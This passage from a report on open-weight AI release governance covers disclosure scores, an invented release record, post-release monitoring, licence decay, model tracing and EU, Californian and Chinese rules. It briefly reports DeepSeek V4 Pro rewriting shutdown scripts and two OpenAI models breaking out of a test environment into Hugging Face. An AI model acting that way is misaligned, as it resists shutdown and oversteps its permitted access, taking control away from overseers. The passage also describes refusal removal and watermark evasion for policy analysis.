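| DeepSeek, R1 | 20% | 20% | 63% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0% | 0% | 63% |

The scores for the release process are higher partly because some of the points are easy to earn. All 13 companies, for instance, published their terms of use and a log of changes. Only seven disclosed risk thresholds, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Twelve companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four had tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Two of the four, IBM and AI21 Labs, had open models. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability tests more often because good scores attract customers, while a published risk could later help someone sue the company.

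These figures measure disclosure, so a company could get full marks even if the threshold it published was reckless. IBM also risked less by disclosing than a company at the frontier would, because a detailed account of a small model for business use reveals few secrets that competitors want. The index leaves out non-profit and academic developers, so it has no score for Ai2.

DeepSeek's score also predates its new policy by more than a year. The three tiers are risk thresholds of a kind, and if the company follows its rules for model cards, it should earn several of the points it missed. However, according to the Stanford researchers' notes on R1, DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained the underlying model on web pages and e-books and still got no point for explaining how it acquired its data, partly because it did not distinguish text it had collected itself from existing public datasets.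 A model card could be similarly vague and still arguably meet the policy's requirement to describe the training data.

### A release record for an invented model

Suppose a research institute wants to publish Heron 2, a mid-sized language model. Its record for biological risk could fit on one page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Heron 2, final weights, for public download. File fingerprint: 7c41e9… |
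| Criterion | After hostile fine-tuning, no more than 40% on 200 private questions about failed laboratory experiments. The top of the margin of error must also be within the limit. Set on 2 March |
| Test | An outside team removed the refusals, retrained the model on biology and gave it web search |
| Result | 62 of 200 correct, or 31% |
| Uncertainty | 6 points either way because of the number of questions, so 25% to 37%. A more skilled team might get a higher score |
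| Exceptions | The team spent $38,000 of a planned $50,000 because its rented computers failed |
| Approver | The chair of the safety board, who did not work on the model |
| Dates | Test finished on 20 April, release approved on 24 April, weights published on 27 April |
| Retest if | The training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release change |

Someone who reads this in two years can follow the decision, because the institute set its limit seven weeks before the test ended and the top of the range, 37%, is within it. The reader could also disagree, because the chair accepted a margin of only three points from a test that had used about three-quarters of its budget. A stricter approver might have asked the team to finish the test.

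The fingerprint is a short code that a standard program computes from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. Without it, nobody could establish whether the file that people downloaded is the file the outside team tested. For example, if the engineers had noticed on 22 April that Heron 2 followed long instructions badly, trained it for two more days and published the improved version under the same name, every other entry in the record would still be true, including the 31% test result and the chair's approval of the release.

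Anyone who has the model file and the record can use the fingerprint to check in a few minutes whether the published model is the version that was tested. Repeating the test would not settle this, because a score of 36% could come from the tested version through chance variation or from a more dangerous version. The engineers might remember which version was published, but they might no longer work there.

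Real model names can be just as ambiguous. "DeepSeek V4 Pro" refers to both the weights from April 2026 and a later version from 13 August. AISI published its hacking results for V4-Pro in July, so they cannot apply to the August version, which Concordia AI assessed later in the year. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Meta were among six companies that had not disclosed how they number and retire versions, and warned that people building on such models might struggle to confirm they had the right one.

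### When a record expires

A release record applies to one model in one form. Each of the five changes that Tse and colleagues treat as grounds for retesting can make it out of date:

| What changes | How it can invalidate the old result |
|---|---|
| Training data | The developer adds recent biology papers, and the model learns techniques it did not know |
| Later training | Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its scores for exploiting security flaws more than doubled |
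| Architecture | A new version accepts images, so a beginner can show it a photograph of a failed experiment |
| Tools | The developer connects the model to a web browser, which lets it look up what it does not know |
| Form of release | The company publishes a model that it had only hosted, and the service guardrails disappear |

The developer does not have to repeat every test. For example, connecting a browser could change how much the model helps with biology, but not whether it has memorised someone's medical records.

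Tse and colleagues call for retesting after a "material" change, but a team in a hurry can convince itself that almost any change is immaterial. A developer could instead require a new record for every new fingerprint. Results from the old record would carry over only if someone outside the training team explained in writing why they still applied, which might take two sentences for a small correction.

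Developers should compare each update with the version that evaluators last tested. Suppose the institute updates Heron 2 ten times, and each update raises its score on the biology questions by one percentage point. Each update looks trivial compared with the previous version, but together they raise the score from 31% in the tested version to 41%, which is over the limit.

A record can also become outdated while the model stays the same. If someone invents a better way to retrain models, the outside team's 31% will no longer be a good estimate of Heron 2's worst case. The institute cannot recall the weights, but it should stop citing the old result as evidence when it decides whether to publish Heron 3.

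### Whether safety margins should stay secret

DeepSeek has some good reasons to keep its safety margins private. A full analysis could show attackers the domain where a model comes closest to a red line and the retraining method that brought it there. Publishing the test questions would let them leak into training data. The company may also worry about lawsuits, but that gives the public no reason to accept the secrecy.

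The security argument for secrecy is weaker when a model's weights are open than when the model is hosted. Once DeepSeek has published a model, a well-funded attacker can retrain it and measure its abilities directly. Hospitals and small governments usually cannot, so secrecy hides the margin mainly from the people the model might harm. It still keeps less capable attackers from learning where to look.

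A developer can also disclose the size of a risk without explaining how to exploit it. OpenAI published the scores of its retrained gpt-oss beside those of human experts and kept the retrained versions private. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers believe that this level of disclosure does little or no harm to security, though describing protections is different from revealing their weakest point.

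The hardest case is a model with a very small margin. If DeepSeek announced that a model was two points from the red line in biology, it would tell attackers which model to download. But if a margin is so small that announcing it would be dangerous, DeepSeek should probably not publish the weights.

For any L3 model it releases, DeepSeek could publish the red line, the estimated residual risk, the likely error in that estimate and the date of the committee's approval, while keeping the prompts and the retraining method private. An outside evaluator could read the full record and publicly confirm that the published figures match it. Concordia AI, which helped write the red lines, would be an obvious candidate.

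## Monitoring a model after its weights are public

A release record describes what a developer knew when it published a model. After that, the developer learns about the model mostly from other people, through public websites, research papers, news reports and messages from users. Most of what people do with the model never appears in these sources.

Monitoring is hard even for hosted models. CAISI held three workshops on the subject in spring 2025, with more than 250 participants, and its staff reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), summarises the results. It found no settled standards for what to measure, how often to measure it or what to do about a worrying result. One participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor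 and impossible to retract". The report collects opinions and does not measure how often monitoring fails, but some participants ran hosting platforms or built products on AI models, so they knew the practical difficulties.

### What the developer can still see

| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Whether interest in the model is growing | Who has the model, what they do with it, and copies from elsewhere |
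| Published derivatives | How people modify the model | Versions that people keep private or do not label |
| Outside research | Flaws that the developer's tests missed | Flaws that nobody has studied yet |
| Reported incidents | Harm that has already happened | Harm that nobody notices or connects with the model |
| Messages from users | Faults in ordinary use | Deliberate misuse, and faults that users do not recognise |
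| Misuse of the developer's hosted version | What some people try to do with the model | People who downloaded it to avoid monitoring |

Download counts are easy to obtain but are an unreliable measure of how widely a model is used. A company whose servers fetch the files every time they restart may account for thousands of downloads, while a cloud provider may download the model once and offer it to a million customers. Participants in the CAISI workshops warned of the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easiest to find. A sudden rise in downloads is a reason to examine the other signals more closely, but it does not measure risk.

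People who remove a model's refusals often publish the result and advertise what they have done, so a search of Hugging Face for "uncensored" models finds many of them. A developer can download the popular ones and repeat its own tests on them to see how far people outside the company have got compared with its worst-case test. But a criminal group that has built a good hacking model has no reason to publish it, so published versions probably understate what the most capable attackers have.

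Outside researchers can find faults that the developer never looked for, but they often take a long time. Even the assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI came out months after the weights. A developer that waits for researchers to study its model unprompted may wait much longer, especially if the model is not popular.

Incident reports are closer to actual harm, but they seldom identify a model. Someone who receives a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Rao and colleagues add that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, that each public database has its own criteria, and that organisations have little incentive to report their own failures. Some participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never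 be recorded as an incident.

A contact address takes little effort to set up and helps with faults that honest users notice. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, held a workshop with the software platform GitHub in April 2024. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which followed the workshop, recommends secure channels for reporting problems. Partnership on AI also recommends that developers follow discussion of their models on forums and social media, and it cautions that reporting channels work only if people know about them and are willing to use them.

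The developer's own hosted service provides the most detailed evidence of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable hosted systems to infer how people misuse downloaded ones. If customers suddenly start asking the hosted model for fraudulent emails in Portuguese, people with the weights are probably producing them too. Changes in the amount of abuse are harder to interpret, because a fall from 500 recorded cases a month to 200 could mean that some people have stopped trying or that they have downloaded the model.

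### What developers commit to

DeepSeek acknowledges in its December 2026 policy that it has less control over how people use a model once the weights are public. 刘's account of the policy covers tests, tiers and approvals, but describes no procedure for monitoring published models. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek sees outsiders' ability to inspect a model's behaviour as one of the benefits of open weights. The company can benefit from this only if someone there reads outsiders' findings and has the authority to act on them.

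Tse and colleagues think methods for monitoring open-weight models are underdeveloped, and cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as an example of a developer acknowledging the gap. This gap is another reason for open-weight developers to keep a large safety margin.

According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recognises that open-weight models are difficult to monitor, and encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the models.

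Developers could still promise more than they usually do. Workshop participants told CAISI that many organisations do not check for violations of their own terms of use, even though people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material. A small institute could commit to testing the twenty most popular derivatives of its model every three months, answering serious reports within five working days and publishing a yearly summary of its findings. These steps would not reveal private misuse, but outsiders could check whether the institute had taken them.

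### How use restrictions get lost

Some developers attach conditions to their weights, such as a ban on using the model for surveillance or harassment. Anyone who modifies the model and uploads the result is supposed to repeat those conditions. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how often people do this on Hugging Face.

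The researchers collected the public information on 2,142,823 models in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They found 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on their use and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps. A step could be fine-tuning, merging two models, or compressing a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They used a program to find restrictions in the licence texts. On 200 texts that they had also classified with human review, 96% of the restrictions the program reported were real, and it found 91% of those that existed.

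The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about an eighth of the original share is left after four steps. For all the original models, a reader could tell from public information whether restrictions applied, but this was true of only 38% of models one step away. The figure rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because by then at least 80% of models have missing or ambiguous information.

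Most derived models are only a few steps from an original, so the result for the first step matters more in practice than the horizon. A business that picks a fine-tuned model from Hugging Face may already be unable to find out what the original model's developer prohibited.

Merging adds a further problem when the parent models have different licence terms. Xu and colleagues found that 6.6% of merged models with both restricted and unrestricted parents had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those with only restricted parents. The difference is small, and the models' ages might explain part of it.

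Ordinary software keeps its licence conditions better than models do. The researchers followed Python packages with strict sharing conditions and scored the licences of the software that depended on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strict). The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then mostly levelled off. Software normally lists the packages it depends on in a machine-readable form, but modified weights contain no such list, so someone has to write down where they came from. The comparison is rough because the two measures are different, but the missing list is a convincing explanation.

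Licence conditions are even less likely to carry over to applications built on a model. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for machine learning, including those that prohibit surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of cases in which someone built an application on a model. It advises developers who need users to comply to use contracts or restrict who can download the model.

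Hosting sites could help by requiring every uploader to state a model's terms. Xu and colleagues simulated such a rule, under which a model with no known terms would count as restricted. When the simulated site enforced the rule for half of the models with missing information, the horizon moved from seven steps to an average of 8.5. At 75% enforcement, the horizon moved to about 20 steps, although the simulations varied widely. A rule that models inherit their parents' terms had no effect below 50% enforcement, partly because many models have no ancestor with stated terms.

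These figures come from one site at one time, and they show what is publicly documented, not what is legally binding. A restriction may still bind someone who has never seen it, and a missing notice is not a sign of misuse. The study also has little bearing on models under the MIT licence, which has almost no restrictions to lose. For those models, it is more serious to lose safety information, such as a warning in the original model card that never reaches the people who use a derivative.

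### Tracing a modified model

The file fingerprint in a release record cannot identify a derivative, because any modification to the model changes the fingerprint. Researchers are therefore developing marks that survive modification, and ways to recognise a model that has no mark.

A watermark in a model's output is a hidden pattern, such as a slight preference for certain words. The software that generates the text can add this pattern, but anyone with the weights can switch to software that does not. A developer can instead build a mark into the weights, either by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase or by adding a faint pattern to the numbers themselves. Anyone who knows the secret can then test a suspect model for the mark. Researchers call some of these marks fingerprints, a term also used for the code in a release record, which works differently.

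Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes to a model, including fine-tuning, merging and compression, can make current watermarks in its output undetectable. Some watermarks in the weights are harder to remove, but they remain vulnerable to attackers who combine several kinds of modification and to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the original model's answers.

Investigators can also compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. This requires no preparation by the developer and takes little computation for a single pair. Checking every model on a hosting site is much harder, because thousands of new models may arrive in a day and existing methods do not handle merged models well.

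Errors also add up. Suppose a site compares two million models with one original, and 20,000 of them really are its descendants. A test that recognises 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models would give these results:

20,000 × 0.95 = 19,000 correct matches

1,980,000 × 0.01 = 19,800 false matches

More than half of the matches would be wrong, so the site could not safely remove models based on the test alone. It could use the matches to decide which models to examine by hand.

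Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing methods in the documentation of ten popular model families or several image and video models. Some developers may have used such methods without saying so. Even when tracing correctly identifies the original model, this is of limited use after a crime because it doesn't identify the person who modified or used the model. Tracing is more useful for finding derivatives that need a warning or a new test.

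### When a published model proves more dangerous than expected

A developer that discovers a serious danger after publishing a model can warn users, publish a corrected version, ask hosting sites for help, assist defenders and change its criteria for releasing the next model. How well each step works depends on whether the danger comes from accidents or deliberate misuse.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts is mainly an accident risk. DeepSeek could warn operators to keep those scripts where the model cannot change them, which would help honest users and give attackers almost nothing. It could put the warning at the top of the model card and send it directly to companies known to host the model, such as NVIDIA. If researchers had instead found that a model was unusually good at designing a pathogen, the developer would do better to inform governments and biosecurity specialists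 first, because a detailed public warning would show attackers which model to download.

A corrected version has a similar limitation, because nobody has to install it. Many honest operators would install a version of V4 Pro that left shutdown scripts alone, but a criminal would keep the old version of a model if the new one was less useful for crime. The correction also doesn't fix existing derivatives, whose makers would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new weights. They are more likely to do this if the developer changes as little as possible apart from the fault.

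Hosting sites can remove a model, hide it from search results or suspend the account that uploaded it. Partnership on AI notes that these measures depend on user accounts, so they affect people who upload models more than those who download them. A developer's licence can also weaken its request to have a model removed. If a derivative of an MIT-licensed model is dangerous but breaks no licence condition, the developer has to rely on the site's own rules. Large sites cannot easily find every violation because they host far more models than anyone can test thoroughly.

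People use modified image models to make synthetic child sexual abuse material, a documented harm that has continued since the models were released. Casper and colleagues examined the technical report for early versions of Stable Diffusion, which other researchers had identified as commonly used for deepfakes. The report did not mention safety filtering of training data, resistance to tampering, tests of modified versions, staged release or tracing.

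Partnership on AI discusses the related problem of sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. The original developer can screen the training data, and people who adapt the model can add filters. Hosting sites can remove versions made for this purpose, application developers can detect such images and let users report them, and social media companies can limit their spread. Most of these measures are still available after the model is published, but screening the training data can then protect only the next model.

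Defenders benefit most from specific information. A developer that discovers a new hacking ability in its model could give security teams the prompts and tools that produced it and a list of the flaws the model found. Z.ai did part of this with its ledger of vulnerabilities before it published GLM-5.3's weights. Once the weights are public, attackers may already be looking for the same flaws, so the developer should privately report the most serious ones to the people who can fix them before it publishes a list.

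The developer also has to find out why its tests missed the danger. For example, if another team used a better retraining method to push the invented Heron 2 over its 40% limit, the institute should use that method to test Heron 3. It should also check whether the first team missed the danger because it left part of its budget unused, and require future teams to use their full budget.

When a release rule compares a new model with published ones, evidence that a published model is more dangerous than previously thought can loosen the review of the new one. Suppose DeepSeek's latest published model is the strongest open-weight model at hacking, with a score of 70, and the company's next candidate scores 78. The higher score puts the candidate in tier L2, so it needs the ethics committee's approval. Outsiders then discover that the published model can score 82 with better tools. If DeepSeek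 updates only the published model's score, the candidate drops to L1 and no longer needs that approval. DeepSeek can avoid this by retesting both models with the better tools and carrying out a red-line analysis whatever the candidate's new tier.

### Who answers for a harmful derivative

Partnership on AI divides responsibility according to the role each organisation plays in bringing an open model to the public. One company may have several roles.

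| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Screen training data, test the model, explain its risks | Cannot see or withdraw copies |
| People who modify the model | Test the modified version and restore lost safeguards | May lack money, skill or information about earlier tests |
| Hosting sites | Moderate uploads, and monitor use if they also run the model | Cannot see copies running elsewhere |
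| Application developers | Add filters, monitor users and respond to complaints | Depend on information from everyone above |

The original developer's test results do not carry over to modified versions of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism ensures that anyone evaluates these versions before people use them, and that accountability weakens each time someone uploads another one.

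*SafeTune* (2026) introduces tools for measuring and repairing safeguards lost in fine-tuning. According to the paper, whoever fine-tunes a model is best placed to test the result. A law firm that adapts a model to legal drafting, for example, knows what it changed and can compare the new version with the original before its staff use it. It is still unclear whether repaired safeguards last through repeated fine-tuning. The tools are free for research and audits but not for commercial use, so a firm may have to pay for them. The cost is small for a law firm, but perhaps not for a volunteer who shares a model for free.

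Hosting sites are easier to identify than anonymous uploaders, so rules are easier to enforce on them. They could check a model's documentation before listing it, but Partnership on AI warns that such reviews would slow projects that publish frequent updates and could make a neutral platform more like a publisher. A site that feared being held responsible for every file might also remove harmless research models. It seems more reasonable to expect a site to act quickly on credible reports and to look more carefully at models that advertise a harmful purpose.

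Responsibility is harder to assign when several people have contributed to the harm. Suppose a company publishes a model, a hobbyist removes its refusals, and someone else merges the result with a model that imitates voices well. A start-up then builds a telephone service on the merged model, and a customer uses it to defraud pensioners. The company can say it published a safe model, the hobbyist can say he had no part in the fraud, and the start-up can say it relied on a public file. Tse and colleagues treat who should bear responsibility for harmful modifications as unresolved. Participants in the CAISI workshops did not agree on who should monitor a system or put things right after an incident.

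*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models should bear a proportionate share of legal responsibility for foreseeable harm. This would give the start-up in the example a reason to check its customers. It would affect the hobbyist much less, since he sells nothing and may be impossible to find.

It is also sensible to hold the original developer responsible for what it could foresee. Developers know that people will remove a model's refusals, so a developer that did not test for this should be held responsible for that failure. But the original developer could not have tested a merger with a voice model that did not yet exist. The start-up could have tested the merged model, and it was the only one of the three parties that could see who was making the calls.

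## Laws, public ratings and whether companies keep to their own criteria

An open-weight developer that breaks its own release criterion may face no consequences. The developer wrote the criterion, ran the test and can change the criterion afterwards. A criterion is binding only if outsiders can tell when the developer has broken it and breaking it has consequences, such as a fine or a lost contract. By December 2026, the European Union and California both had laws requiring the largest developers to write criteria for severe risks and follow them. Neither law sets a capability level above which a developer must keep its weights private.

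### When an open model loses its exemption in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. To qualify, a model needs a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Ai2's 2023 licence for medium-risk artifacts would probably not have qualified, because it did not let people distribute the original artifact.

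The exemption ends if a model has systemic risk, which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. An open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, and the Act also presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is:

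training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × pieces of text

If the invented Heron 2 had 30 billion weights and the institute trained it on 10 trillion pieces of text, the training would take 1.8 × 10^24 calculations, less than a fifth of the limit. The institute would probably keep its exemption. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion pieces of text would take 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, which is over the limit. Its developer would have the full set of duties even if it gave away the weights, data and code.

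This limit is easy to check, but it measures how much computation went into training rather than how dangerous the model is. A model below the limit could still be unusually good at hacking, which is a good reason for the Commission to have the power to designate such models.

The rules have much less effect on people who modify models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result would therefore usually have none of a provider's duties.

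### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with hostile prompts, to reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft (*Article 55*, in the unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this, and companies that don't sign it have to demonstrate compliance in another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai.

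*Code of Practice*, an unofficial website by Zacherl (2025), reproduces the code's full text. For each major systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. In METR's template, a model reaches the example tier for hacking if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The signatory chooses the threshold itself. It must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin.

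The Code therefore sets the form of a release criterion and lets each company choose the level. But every signatory has to consider cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek has not signed, but its policy covers nearly the same four domains and describes loss of control with almost the same list of behaviours. The Code may already be influencing companies that have not signed it.

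The Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough against attack, including hostile fine-tuning, for the way the company plans to distribute the model. This is the closest the Code comes to a release criterion for open weights. Read strictly, it would stop a company from publishing the weights of any model that is acceptable only because it refuses dangerous requests.

The Code is also stricter than DeepSeek about reference models. A signatory can skip some of the work if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have had a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about it and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. DeepSeek compares its candidates with the strongest open-weight model, whether or not anyone has judged that model safe. Under the Code,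 one developer's careless release would not automatically make it easier for another to release a model.

The four roles in METR's template (oversight, ownership, support and assurance) come from the Code. A large company can meet the requirement by having a board committee oversee the process, making the heads of research or product responsible for the risks they create, and appointing another executive, who is not responsible for research or products, to monitor those risks. It also needs someone to check that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist because this part of the commitment most needed clarifying. The Code does not require a company to give any of these people a veto.

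A signatory must instead explain how it made the decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the remaining risk, give details of the safety margin and state what would invalidate the reasoning. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Unlike DeepSeek, which keeps its safety margins internal, a signatory has to show its margins to a regulator, though the public may see only a summary.

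The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but does not have to approve it. It can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the company immediately sends its reasons for releasing the model. A three-week delay may matter little for a hosted model, but with an open-weight model, thousands of people might already have the files when regulators first see the full test results.

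Signatories also have deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

| What the model helped cause | Time to send a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved. If police suspect that someone used a hosted model in an attack, OpenAI can search its records. A developer whose model was downloaded has no such records and may never find out, so the time limit may never start.

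### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Enforcement starts only in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began, such as DeepSeek's R1, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

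The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. None of these early steps has yet tested whether a company's release criteria were adequate.

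The regulator is also small. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counted 38 people on the new enforcement team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU does not always hear about problems quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

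The AI Office can also order a provider to take a model off the market. This threat is powerful against a hosted service but weak after an open release. A fine would still hurt the company, so for open weights the law works mainly by making companies more careful before release.

### California and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses, but the company chooses them. According to a line of the law quoted in METR's template, the company must also describe how it "approaches" incorporating national and international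 standards, which is a weaker duty than meeting them.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It also must not make materially false statements about its compliance with its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue condition.

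The law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore raise a threshold, publish the weights the next day and explain the change four weeks later. This would probably damage its reputation, but it could still comply with the requirement to follow its framework. Requiring companies to publish both documents before the change takes effect would close most of this gap.

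China updated its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and has no penalties of its own, to version 3.0 in September 2026. The 2025 version warned that flaws in open models can spread to products built on them and that criminals can retrain such models, but it did not specify when a developer should withhold weights. DeepSeek took its red lines from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory three months after version 3.0 appeared, which suggests that the official framework did not give DeepSeek limits it could use.

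In a technical document published in 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee said that public chatbots should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they should not answer. This is a release criterion written by someone other than the developer. However, it concerns refusals on a hosted service, which are weak evidence of how a model will behave once people download its weights.

| Rule | Who sets the limit for severe risks | What happens if a company ignores it |
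|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office | Corrective measures or a fine |
| SB 53 | The company, which must publish it | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| China's framework 3.0 | The company, with official guidance | No penalty under the framework itself |

### What the AI Safety Index measures

Public ratings can put pressure on companies that these laws barely reach. The Future of Life Institute graded nine of them in its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale with a maximum of 4.3.

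Anthropic came first with 2.66. Developers that have published open weights scored as follows:

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

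The reviewers were especially critical of how companies make decisions. They recommended removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases. The four lowest-scoring companies in the table had not published a safety framework, so outsiders could not tell who made the final decision.

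If no one at OpenAI could overrule its advisers, their approval would be required, at least for severe risks. This change would matter most for open releases.

The index measures what companies disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot always distinguish poor transparency from poor safety. Mistral, for example, received an F but may have better procedures than it has made public. It signed the Code of Practice, which requires a provider of models with systemic risk to give the AI Office a framework but does not always require the provider to publish it. Mistral could easily have reported better procedures in the survey, but it did not respond, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba.

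The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a halt to developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could do badly on both and still test its models thoroughly. Companies also score higher on a third indicator if they protect their models against fine-tuning that removes safeguards, which a developer of open weights can hardly do. These are only three of 37 indicators, so they cannot account for most of the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

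Some of the grades are also out of date, because the evidence predates DeepSeek's December policy and Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3. DeepSeek should get a better grade for its framework next time, but its grade for risk assessment should depend on whether it carries out the policy.

### How far companies have kept their promises

The most systematic study of whether companies keep their promises covers more than release criteria. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani examined eight commitments that companies had made to the US government from 2023 onwards, including testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting what models can and cannot do. The researchers broke each commitment down into specific actions and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour.

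OpenAI did best, with 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 probably had good security but did not disclose it, so the study shows that outsiders could not confirm the companies had kept their promise, not that the companies broke it. That is still a serious failing, because the promise was made to the public.

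None of the eight commitments specified when a company should withhold a model. A company could find a serious danger in testing, publish the results and still release the model without breaking any of them. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would obey a release threshold. It does suggest that voluntary promises without a deadline, a regulator or a standard form of evidence lead to very uneven behaviour.

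The releases of gpt-oss, Inkling and GLM-5.3 also do not show whether the companies' criteria were binding, because in each case the company concluded that it could do what it had planned. A model that failed the criterion when customers were waiting and the launch date was already public would be a much better test.

The Code of Practice should eventually produce better evidence. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year, and record and explain each time they did not follow them. The Code does not require them to publish these records, but the AI Office could publish totals, such as the number of companies that departed from their own criteria before a release, without revealing trade secrets.

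### Frameworks that changed in 2025 and 2026

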